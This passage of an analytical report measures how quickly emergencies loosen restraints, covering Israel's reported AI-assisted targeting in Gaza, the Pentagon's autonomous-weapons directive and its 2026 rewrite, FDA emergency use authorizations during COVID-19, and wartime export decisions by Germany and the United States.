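In a written reply to *The Guardian*, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike, never by category. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. UPI (2024) reported that on 7 April 2024 the IDF's spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations.

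The military's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, in which a serving officer described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". The military's other main claim, that its legal policy did not change during the war, could be true even if the *Times* is right. International law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive, but it sets no numerical limit. A ceiling on civilian deaths is one of what the military, in its reply, calls "additional restrictions" in its own directives, and a commander can relax those without changing the legal policy. But a standing allowance of 15 or 20 deaths per junior operative would contradict the military's claim that it never decides by category.

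The evidence for the same-day order is stronger than the evidence for the Lavender approval because it comes from many more people. Human Rights Watch could not document when, where or how much the military used any of these tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The two-week figure is an estimate from anonymous insiders, and the military disputes their account.

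### A review that forbids no weapon

American policy on autonomous weapons is based on Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an opponent who tries to defeat it. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for input.

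A fully autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, it must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-ranking officer. Before fielding, it must be approved by the vice chairman, the under secretary for policy and the under secretary for acquisition. If its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, it needs both approvals again.

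Many weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that an operator supervises while they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
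- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). This makes any loosening of the restraint hard to date, because officials can approve one weapon after another under an unchanged review process, without lifting a ban. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons. No reports contradicted this, but the Pentagon had not directly stated that it had deployed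 none.

Some American weapons look like held-back capabilities. The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the defence company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must still decide whether the drone attacks. Just Security treats this as a choice about how to use the weapon, but says such choices often reflect technical weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking or difficulty with unexpected surroundings.

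### The rewrite of 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* links this policy to growing unease in the Senate. The instruction targeted limits that companies had set and did not change Directive 3000.09. By February the Pentagon was in open dispute with one of those companies, Anthropic.

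On 5 June, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update the directive.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected within a week, in a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June. Gallego (2026) argued that a hasty update could lead American weapons to kill American troops, allies or local civilians. An ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces, and an adversary could exploit this by tricking a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego doubted that anyone could analyse these risks properly in 90 days, and asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June, including whether the United States had briefed allies about autonomous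 weapons on their territory. But the House Armed Services Committee had approved a bill on 5 June that also told the Pentagon to update the directive, while senators wanted to put the review process into law.

A rewrite could greatly loosen the policy by changing a definition, without abolishing the review. Semi-autonomous weapons may attack a "specific target group" without senior review, so a broader definition of that phrase could exempt more weapons. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby. If a new policy allowed this, some weapons that now need two rounds of approval might need none.

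No rewritten directive had been made public by 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished it and kept it internal, although that would be unusual. It cleared the 2023 version for public release, and the Federation of American Scientists was describing the 2012 version within about a week of its date. A missed deadline seems more likely, but the only evidence for this is the absence of an announcement.

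Other parts of the system did change. In late June the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed Western reporting on a revised American doctrine for choosing targets (*媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用*, 2026). Under current rules people initiate each action, but the doctrine reportedly describes a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs attributed the revision to years of study, so it probably began well before NSPM-11. Around the start of July Hegseth put one manager in charge of buying uncrewed systems, according to Williams's *Under new management* (2026).

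*Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command and is meant to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The memo sets targets of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operation. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The command could greatly shorten delays in fielding and scaling drones, but it does not itself permit any weapon that the directive restrains.

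### What did the rules hold back?

| Change | Clock starts | Decision or target date | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel lets officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike | Attack, 7 October 2023 | Same day | Hours |
| Israel approves reliance on Lavender | Attack, 7 October 2023 | About 21 October 2023 | About 2 weeks |
| United States rewrites Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Not public by 5 December 2026 | At least 6 months |
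| United States sets up Autonomous Warfare Command | Announcement, 30 September 2026 | 1 October 2027 (planned) | 12 months |

The American periods start from an order because no single shock set off the change. Rivals may have prompted it. The Congressional Research Service notes the argument that the United States might have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do, and Just Security dates Russia's deployment of the V2U, a drone that is probably autonomous, to February 2025. The White House took about 16 months from then just to order a review.

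The attack on Israel explains only part of the gap. Israel changed a combat order, which any army can do quickly, whereas the United States was revising the policy by which it develops and fields weapons. The Israeli air force was also already able to do what the ceiling had prevented. If the Pentagon had cancelled Directive 3000.09, a few drones like the Altius might have flown with less supervision the next day, but most of the weapons it governs would still have needed building or testing. The law was not the main obstacle to a faster rewrite. A deputy secretary approved the 2023 text, so the Pentagon's leaders could probably replace it in days if a war made them want to.

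The directive would not have stopped an American version of what Israel reportedly did with Lavender. Lavender produces names but does not fire weapons, so it probably would not count as a weapon, and a commander could adopt it without the senior review. American forces already use similar software. Sputnik cites press reports that they chose targets in Iran with the Maven Smart System, which drew on Anthropic's model Claude. In his first question to Hegseth, which covered such tools as well as weapons, Gallego asked how the new directive would keep AI-generated targeting recommendations from causing friendly-fire deaths among American troops.

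## How much did emergency approval speed up medicines?

Medicines regulators publish the dates of their decisions, so their delays are easier to measure than those of armies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the first three COVID-19 vaccines it authorized in a median of 21 days, compared with a median of 12 months for new vaccines in the previous decade. But it authorized the first, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, 311 days after the government determined that there was an emergency. The review took 21 of those days, and nearly all the rest went into developing the vaccine and testing whether it worked. Emergency policy had a greater effect on the timing of diagnostic tests, which it delayed by several weeks, and of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that the FDA authorized very quickly before withdrawing the authorization eleven weeks later.

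### How an emergency use authorization works

Companies normally can't market a new drug, vaccine or medical test in the United States until FDA has approved or cleared it. With an emergency use authorization (EUA), FDA can allow the use of an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, on weaker evidence. FDA has had this power since 2004, when the main worry was an attack with something like anthrax.

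Two political decisions must come before an emergency approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, a cabinet secretary must first determine that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The Secretary of Homeland Security does this for a threatened attack at home, the Secretary of Defense for a threat to American forces, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a disease. Homeland Security can also start the process by identifying a serious threat in advance. The HHS secretary then declares that circumstances justify the emergency use of a type of product, such as tests or vaccines.

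FDA may then authorize a product if it concludes that the disease is serious or life-threatening, the product "may be effective" against it, the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and no adequate, approved alternative is available. Full approval requires much firmer proof that a product works. The law requires officials to consider data from well-controlled clinical trials "if available", so they can authorize a product that has never been tested in such a trial.

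Each authorization comes with conditions. Doctors and patients must be told that the product has only emergency status and what its risks are, and patients must also be told that they may refuse it. Someone, usually the manufacturer, has to monitor and report side effects. FDA can also restrict who may distribute or administer the product, and it can relax the usual rules on manufacturing quality. An EUA ends when the health secretary ends the declaration behind it. FDA can revoke it earlier if the product no longer meets the criteria or to protect public health.

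The final step can be very quick if a product is ready. The dates in FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* show that the agency authorized a test for H7N9 bird flu three days after the April 2013 declaration, a military test for Ebola one day after the August 2014 declaration, and a vaccine for mpox on the same day as the August 2022 declaration. These intervals make the process look faster than it is, because officials can put off the declaration until they have something to authorize. Ebola, for example, had been spreading in West Africa for months by August 2014. Without an outbreak, the declaration itself can take weeks. According to HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026), the defence secretary made a determination about battlefield injuries on 15 July 2026, and the health secretary issued the declaration for pain drugs 47 days later. The law allows 45 days for deciding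 whether to issue one.

### Twenty-one days or twelve months?

In *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration*, Lythgoe and Middleton (2021) measured review times from a company's application to the regulator's decision. The FDA reviewed the Pfizer vaccine in 21 days, Moderna's in 18 and Janssen's in 23. For the 21 new vaccines it approved between 2010 and 2020, the median review took 12 months. By this measure, the emergency reviews were about 17 times as fast.

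An emergency review requires less evidence than a full one, however. For a COVID-19 vaccine EUA, the FDA wanted at least half of the trial participants to be followed for two months after vaccination, whereas full approval required six months. Full approval also required more data about the factories (MacMillan, 2022, *Emergency Use Authorization Vs. Full FDA Approval*). Pfizer's vaccine received full approval eight months after its EUA. This is probably a better estimate of the time saved by the emergency route than the eleven-month gap between the medians, because it compares the same vaccine at the same agency under the same pressure.

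Review times can easily mislead. Canada's regulator took a median of 84 days to review COVID-19 vaccines, four times as long as the FDA, but it authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 9 December 2020, two days before the FDA did. Pfizer had applied in Canada on 9 October, before it knew whether the vaccine worked, and the regulator reviewed the evidence as it arrived. Lythgoe and Middleton calculate that companies applied in Canada an average of 65 days earlier than in the United States or the European Union, which cancelled out any meaningful delay.

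Political pressure affected at most the last few days of the American review. FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4 for the Pfizer vaccine on 10 December. Peter Marks, the agency's top vaccine official, had expected a decision within "days to a week" of the meeting, but FDA authorized the vaccine the next day. According to *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use* (Mezher, 2020), the White House chief of staff had reportedly told FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorize it before Saturday or risk losing his job, though Hahn disputed this. Regulators in Britain, Canada, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had already authorized the vaccine, which added to the pressure. Still, FDA's own assessment of the data was favourable, and most of the advisers who did not vote yes objected only to including 16- and 17-year-olds.

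The agency had also resisted pressure earlier, when it published its two-month safety requirement in October 2020 after a dispute with the White House. Marks called the vaccine standard an "emergency use authorization-plus", meaning it would be closer to full approval than the law required.

### Where the other 290 days went

The interval for the Pfizer vaccine divides like this:

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share |
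|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the vaccine and testing it, up to the first result on effectiveness | 4 February to 9 November | 279 | 90% |
| Completing the data and the application | 9 to 20 November | 11 | 4% |
| FDA review | 20 November to 11 December | 21 | 7% |

On 4 February there was no vaccine for a policy to hold back. The health secretary did not make the declaration for drugs and vaccines until 27 March, but this caused no delay because no vaccine was close to ready. The Pfizer vaccine arguably became a held-back capability only on 9 November, when the company announced that it was more than 90 percent effective. Counted from that date, the permission delay was 32 days.

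Pfizer's vaccine got through trials and review much faster than earlier vaccines, and most of the time saved came before the review. For the 21 earlier vaccines, the median time from the first human trial to approval was just over eight years, including about a year of review. Pfizer's vaccine had about six months of human trials before the application, then 21 days of review. On these rough figures, the shorter review accounts for only about an eighth of the time saved. The comparison somewhat overstates the speedup, because most of the earlier vaccines were for flu or meningococcal disease and probably few were as urgent.

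Money was one reason for the speed. *Federal Efforts Accelerate Vaccine and Therapeutic Development* (2020), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes Operation Warp Speed, a federal programme that had announced more than $10 billion for six vaccine candidates by October 2020. A company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production. The government took on the financial risk of starting production during the trials, knowing that it might have to throw the doses away. It also backed several vaccine technologies in case one failed. The government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion.

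Some of the 290 days were due to FDA policy. FDA had decided that it would not expect to authorize a vaccine without data from phase 3 trials, the large final trials in which thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo. It also asked for a vaccine to cut infections or serious illness by at least half. The law did not require FDA to do either. If it had accepted laboratory results and small trials, Pfizer could have applied months earlier. But the trial data gathered in those months also showed that the vaccine worked, which authorization alone could not have done.

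After the authorization, supply limited how fast people could be vaccinated. Of the first 6.4 million doses, US officials sent 2.9 million to the states, held 2.9 million for second injections and reserved the rest for emergencies. The first shipments were therefore enough to start vaccinating less than 1 percent of Americans, and doses bought beyond the first 100 million might not arrive until June or July 2021. Experts told GAO that most vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic and that too few plants could fill and seal vials. One plant was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week, and some countries had restricted exports.

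### Would deliberate infection have been faster?

Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants because researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus in daily life. In a human challenge trial, researchers give a few dozen volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, then deliberately expose them to the virus and learn within weeks whether the vaccine protects people. Researchers had long used the method for flu, cholera and malaria. In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed it for COVID-19, and tens of thousands of people later signed up as willing to take part.

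No country ran such a trial before the first vaccines were authorized. Britain announced funding for one in October 2020, and its researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021, three months after the American authorization. That study did not test a vaccine, because the researchers first had to find the smallest dose of virus that would reliably cause an infection.

Supporters argued that healthy young adults faced a small risk and could consent to it, and that every week gained would save many lives. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable cure for serious cases and did not know the long-term effects, so volunteers could not properly judge the risk. Results from healthy people in their twenties might also be a poor guide to how well a vaccine would protect 80-year-olds, who needed it most.

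A challenge trial, in which volunteers are deliberately infected, probably would not have brought the Pfizer vaccine forward by much. FDA required two months of safety data from a large number of people in any case. Pfizer had its first result on effectiveness on 9 November and applied 11 days later, with data up to 14 November. Even if a challenge trial had proved in September that the vaccine worked, Pfizer would still have been waiting for the safety data in early November. A challenge trial would have saved substantial time only if FDA had also shortened the safety follow-up, or if the large trial had started earlier. It might have helped more with later vaccines, or in an epidemic that spread too slowly for an ordinary trial to produce a quick result.

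### The tests that laboratories could not use

The delay in testing is much easier to blame on the rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) confirmed the first American case on 20 January 2020, and the declaration for tests took effect on 4 February. CDC usually receives the first authorization in an outbreak, and FDA expected CDC's test to meet the country's early needs. But many laboratories could not use the test for weeks, and FDA had authorized no other, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022).

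FDA was slow to notice that fewer public laboratories were testing than it had assumed, because it dealt with test developers and not with the laboratories that ran the tests. It learned this from the media. On 21 February it asked CDC, which replied that only seven public laboratories were using the test, according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*. On 29 February FDA announced that laboratories certified for complex testing could use their own tests before FDA had authorized them.

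The permission delay was therefore 25 days from the declaration, or 40 from the first confirmed case. A laboratory that already had a working test lacked only permission to use it, so the test was a held-back capability. Nobody seems to have counted how many laboratories were in that position in early February. According to GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), the number of authorized tests and sample-collection devices rose from 2 at the end of February to 23 a month later and 117 by the end of May. The new policy does not explain the whole rise, because developers also needed time to create the tests.

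FDA then loosened its rules considerably. In March it extended early use to tests from commercial manufacturers and adopted a similar policy for antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection. By the end of April, companies were selling more than 150 antibody tests without an EUA. Some performed badly, and others came with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19 or had FDA approval, according to MedTech Dive. Most of the 237 developers who answered the inspector general's survey had never taken a product through FDA.

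FDA's median review time for vaccines was 21 days, but there is no reliable median for tests. An emergency application for a commercial test ran to 100 or 200 pages instead of the usual 2,000 or so, but FDA decided to accept every request, and they piled up. The inspector general found that weeks or months might have passed before FDA reviewed a test that was already in use and made the developer correct its faults. As of 30 September 2021, FDA had authorized 412 tests and had another 370 in the queue, which it was letting laboratories use unreviewed. The agency's tracking was also incomplete. According to an archived FDA page, consultants recommended automating it to give a fuller picture of the time from application to decision, and the agency agreed.

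The vaccines and treatments had no comparable backlog. FDA reviewed each of its first 13 emergency applications for them in less than 90 days, according to Pink Sheet's *Pandemic Perspectives*. So the speed of the emergency route depended partly on how many applicants used it at once.

### Eleven weeks of hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine for hospitalized COVID-19 patients who could not take part in a clinical trial. The declaration that allowed emergency use of drugs had taken effect the day before. (The GAO dates that declaration to 24 March, but the FDA lists that date for the declaration covering medical devices.) Both drugs were already approved for other diseases, including malaria, so factories were making them and doctors knew their usual side effects.

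FDA authorized chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 very quickly, but the drugs turned out not to work against it. FDA cited no clinical trial data for this use and described the clinical evidence as anecdotal in its authorization letter. It published details of the evidence only when it revoked the emergency use authorization on 15 June 2020, 79 days after issuing it. By then, a randomized trial and reports of heart problems had persuaded FDA that the drugs were unlikely to help and that their benefits no longer outweighed their risks. The authorization also raised demand, and FDA reported shortages that affected people who took the drugs for approved uses such as lupus.

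Remdesivir, an antiviral drug, received its EUA on 1 May 2020, supported by a randomized, placebo-controlled trial. FDA first limited it to patients with severe disease, extended it to all hospital patients in August after another trial, and fully approved it for most hospital patients on 22 October. Convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who have recovered, received an EUA on 23 August without a well-controlled randomized trial. FDA later revoked that EUA.

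Pink Sheet reports that government bodies requested two of the three authorizations that FDA reviewed fastest, and that FDA later revoked or limited both. One was almost certainly for hydroxychloroquine. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an agency could plausibly review a request from its own government less critically.

### How the authorizations ended

The vaccine authorizations lasted much longer. FDA revoked those for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines on 27 August 2025, when Pfizer's had been in force for more than four and a half years. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) states that the agency revoked them because there were now approved vaccines for some of the people the EUAs covered, and because widespread immunity had reduced severe illness and deaths. It also states that safety concerns were not the basis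 for the decision.

The same day, FDA approved updated versions of the vaccines, but only for people aged 65 and over and younger people with a high-risk condition. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions on their use* that the Pfizer vaccine was no longer authorized for children under five. That left Moderna's Spikevax as the only option for the youngest, and only for those at high risk. Pfizer had warned of possible shortages, but FDA rejected its objections. Paul Offit, a pediatrician in Philadelphia, pointed out that COVID-19 had put thousands of healthy children in hospital. Doctors could still give the vaccines to healthy younger people outside the approved terms, although Offit was not sure that insurers would pay or that pharmacists would accept the legal risk.

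When the emergency use authorization ended, FDA also wanted new placebo-controlled trials before it would approve the vaccines for healthy people under 65. This made the rules for those people stricter than they had been a year earlier. The change came as much from new leadership and a new policy as from the fading of the epidemic. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, presented it as fulfilling promises to end vaccine mandates and the COVID-19 emergency.

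Tests and treatments kept their emergency route even longer. On 29 June 2026 Kennedy determined that the circumstances justifying it no longer existed. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026) says the three declarations for devices, including tests, end on 26 December 2026. The one for drugs and biological products ends on 29 June 2027. According to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), HHS meant these periods to give companies time to apply for full approval. Some products still need that approval. For example, FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* lists the antiviral Paxlovid as approved for certain adults but available to adolescents only under an EUA.

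The declaration for tests will have lasted almost seven years. The federal public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the declarations behind EUAs are legally separate and do not end with it. The deliberate GPS error, by contrast, was restored four months after the Gulf War. Ending a medical declaration is harder because it takes products away from patients and companies who rely on them, which is why the law requires advance notice.

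### Do faster decisions save lives?

The case for an emergency route is very strong for the vaccines. Nearly 300,000 people in the United States had died of COVID-19 by 11 December 2020, and more than a million had by late May 2022. A normal 12-month review would have kept the Pfizer vaccine from the public until November 2021. The vaccine prevented 95 percent of cases in a large trial, and hundreds of thousands more people were about to die. Few of the risks that a longer review might have found could have outweighed the benefit of vaccinating people sooner.

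It is harder to say whether FDA should have cut the 21 days further. The first shipments held 2.9 million doses, and CDC's advisers had recommended giving them to health workers and residents of care homes, so approving the vaccine even a week sooner might have saved a good number of lives. But FDA officials and others told GAO that people might refuse a vaccine if they thought the agency had lowered its standards. FDA tried to reassure them partly by holding a public meeting of outside experts. If the meeting persuaded even a small share of the population to accept the vaccine, it may well have been worth the wait.

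The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Improving the FDA* argues that the agency moved too slowly on rapid tests, could have been quicker without sacrificing safety, and should have to publish an official account of the harm its delays caused. Such an account would correct a bias in the evidence that makes caution look safer than it was. Bad products that FDA permits leave a record, such as a revocation letter or one of the more than 18,000 reports of problems with COVID-19 tests that it had received by the end of 2021, but nobody files a report about the infections that a laboratory missed because FDA held back a good test.

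Haste did lead to errors, mostly where evidence was missing. FDA had data from a trial of 44,000 people when it authorized the Pfizer vaccine and from a randomized trial when it authorized remdesivir, and both later won full approval. It had no trial data when it authorized hydroxychloroquine. Authorizing a treatment too early can also slow the search for a better one. Three groups told GAO that the public tended to take an emergency use authorization as a recommendation, and one worried that authorizing convalescent plasma would make it harder to run trials of more promising antibody drugs.

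Waiting for more evidence made sense for an unproven drug, but letting certified laboratories use their own tests earlier would probably have done more good than harm. In February 2020 the country was relying on a single test that many laboratories could not get to work. The argument for earlier use is much weaker for the antibody tests that inexperienced companies put on sale that spring, since buyers had no good way to tell which ones worked.

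FDA's ability to correct mistakes quickly also mattered. It ended the use of hydroxychloroquine under the EUA after 79 days with one letter, but acting was harder with hundreds of unreviewed tests in use. Officials told GAO that the risks of letting laboratories use unauthorized tests began to outweigh the benefits as the number of tests grew. The agency did not start to phase out that policy until November 2021, more than 20 months after it began.

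## Do crises loosen export controls or tighten them?

Emergencies can push export controls either way. In March 2020, while the FDA was hurrying tests and drugs into use, Germany banned the export of masks. Two years later, Germany dropped its refusal to send weapons to Ukraine two days after Russia invaded. Governments mostly kept what they feared running short of and released what they could spare for a friendly country, unless they thought a weapon might widen the war. But some of the biggest recent changes, to the American rules on large drones and AI chips, came from commercial rivalry and bargaining rather than an emergency.

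### How a licence works

An export control is a government rule that bans sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Some licence applications face a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse them unless the applicant gives an unusually good reason, while others get case-by-case review, with no default answer. A licence can also carry conditions on end use. For example, a missile buyer may have to promise not to fire it across a certain border, or may need permission before passing it on to another country.

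A minister can often change the default without asking parliament. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of AI chips, and a 2018 law exempts its export rules from the public notice and comment period required for most federal regulations. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of one class of chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it was published. The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. The number of rejected applications therefore understates how many exports a presumption of denial prevents.

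### Germany's two days

For years Germany had refused to export arms to war zones or let other countries send German-made arms there, according to the German broadcaster DW. In January 2022, with Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border, it offered Ukraine 5,000 helmets. Days earlier, DW reports, it had withheld permission for Estonia to give Ukraine some old German howitzers. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) found in *Waffenlieferungen an die Ukraine aus westlichen Ländern* (2022) that Germany rejected all weapons deliveries to Ukraine until 25 February, the day after the invasion.

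At 19:01 on Saturday 26 February 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced on Twitter that Germany would send 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from its army's stocks to Ukraine. Germany also let the Netherlands send 400 German-made anti-tank weapons and Estonia send nine howitzers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). Scholz confirmed the date of the decision to parliament the next day (*Policy statement by Olaf Scholz*, 2022).

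The howitzers, apparently the ones Germany had blocked in January, are an unusually clear example of a held-back capability because the guns worked, Estonia wanted to send them, Ukraine wanted them, and only German approval was missing.

The legal process did little to slow the decision. Germany's constitution requires the federal government to approve any transfer of weapons of war. In *Waffenlieferungen an die Ukraine*, a list of questions from the far-right AfD party, Springer, Gauland and colleagues argued that this means the whole cabinet. The cabinet met on 23 February and not again until 9 March. The justice minister had said that the Federal Security Council, a committee of ministers that meets in secret, made the decision. But in a later written answer, also titled *Waffenlieferungen an die Ukraine* (2022), the Bundesregierung (federal government) said that no law required it to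 involve the council. The chancellery and the ministries concerned had made the decision themselves. Officials then issued two licences for each export, one under the law on weapons of war and one under the law on foreign trade.

The refusal was a political commitment and was not written into law. Scholz's coalition had set out its position on arms exports in its founding agreement only months earlier. The legal commentary *Das Ende der Zurückhaltung* ("The end of restraint") (Ley, 2022) describes the decision as a break with that agreement.

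Delivery was nearly as fast. Springer and colleagues cite a report in the newspaper *BILD* that Germany handed over the weapons on 2 March, four days after the decision. The government had not published a handover date, so the date relies on that one report.

Germany was much slower to send larger weapons. It announced its first heavy ones, Gepard anti-aircraft tanks, on 26 April, two months after the invasion. The defence minister later warned parliament that the army had given away about as many howitzers and rocket launchers as it responsibly could, according to the Bundesregierung's record of the question session. Scholz left office in May 2025 without sending Taurus cruise missiles, which can fly more than 500 kilometres. The February decision removed the general ban, but each new type of weapon still needed its own decision.

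### Why did ATACMS take so much longer?

The Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) is an American ground-launched ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres. Ukraine had wanted it since the invasion, and in 2022 the Kremlin called sending it a red line. On 22 July 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said Biden was not prepared to provide the missile because the United States also had to avoid "heading down the road towards a third world war" (Aspen Security Forum, *Closing Fireside Chat with Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

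The Kyiv Independent reported that the refusal was still in force in July 2023. By then Ukraine had been firing British Storm Shadow and French SCALP missiles, which have a range of about 250 kilometres, for two months. Russia had not responded by attacking NATO, which weakened the argument that supplying another missile of similar range would start a world war.

The United States then relented in stages. On 17 October 2023 it confirmed sending a version with a range of about 165 kilometres, which Ukraine had just used against two airfields in occupied territory. The 300-kilometre version followed in an aid package of 12 March 2024, but Sullivan disclosed this only in late April, according to Defense One's *US will ‘continue to provide' ATACMS to Ukraine, national security advisor says* (2024). Biden first allowed Ukraine to fire these missiles deep into Russia on 17 November 2024, 33 months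 after the invasion, according to ABC News' *Biden authorizes Ukraine to use US-supplied long-range missiles*.

In April 2025 Sullivan gave a different reason for the original refusal. He told an audience at Harvard that the Defense Secretary and the military had advised Biden that the United States did not have enough ATACMS to share, according to Espreso's *Former Biden advisor explains U.S. delay in supplying ATACMS to Ukraine* (2025). Censor.NET's *Biden administration did not provide Ukraine with ATACMS for long time* quotes him as saying he did not think he had ever linked the missile to fear of a third world war, but the 2022 transcript shows that he had.

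Sullivan's later account could still be partly true. Governments do not like to reveal shortages to an enemy, so he may have given the reason that was safer to state in public. General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, did mention the shortage while the US was still refusing to send the missiles. Militarnyi's *US will not provide Ukraine with ATACMS missiles yet* quotes him as saying that the US had relatively few of them and needed to keep enough for its own army. Defense One adds that the White House became more comfortable sending the long-range version once manufacturers had produced more.

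The long-range missiles were in Ukraine by 24 April 2024, but Ukraine was not allowed to fire them deep into Russia for almost seven more months. American stocks could no longer explain this delay, since the missiles had already been delivered. A shortage might have justified saving them for the best targets, but Ukraine could have made that choice itself. Fear of escalation therefore probably accounts for most of this last delay, while both fear and limited stocks contributed to the earlier ones.

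Russia's actions helped change Biden's mind both times. Sullivan said the March 2024 shipment was partly a response to Russia's use of North Korean ballistic missiles and its renewed attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The November permission came as Russia deployed thousands of North Korean troops. These actions made it easier for the White House to present its decisions as responses to Russia.

Both problems were smaller with the first weapons Germany sent to Ukraine. A Stinger reaches a few kilometres and an anti-tank weapon a few hundred metres, so Ukraine could not use them to hit a distant Russian city. The German army also evidently thought it could spare them.

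### The masks of 2020

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Germany banned exports of masks, gloves and protective suits on 4 March, 34 days later. The ban applied even to other members of the European Union's single market, and some of them introduced restrictions too. From 15 March, a European Commission regulation required a licence to send protective equipment outside the EU, and Germany lifted its national ban a few days later. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency began restricting exports of certain masks and gloves on 7 April, 68 days after the declaration. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with new export bans or limits.

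These governments were adding a restraint, so there is no permission delay to measure. They could still act as fast as governments lifting a restraint because, in both cases, ministers already had the legal power to do so. Customs officers could also enforce a ban at once by stopping lorries. The EU let its licensing rule lapse after about ten weeks, once supplies had improved.

The bans were meant to keep equipment for a country's own hospitals. But if every producing country holds back its output, countries without factories get nothing, and a country that makes one item may lose access to another that it has to import. American vaccine makers ran into this problem later in the year, when foreign export restrictions made some of their supplies harder to get.

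### Does scarcity at home predict the direction?

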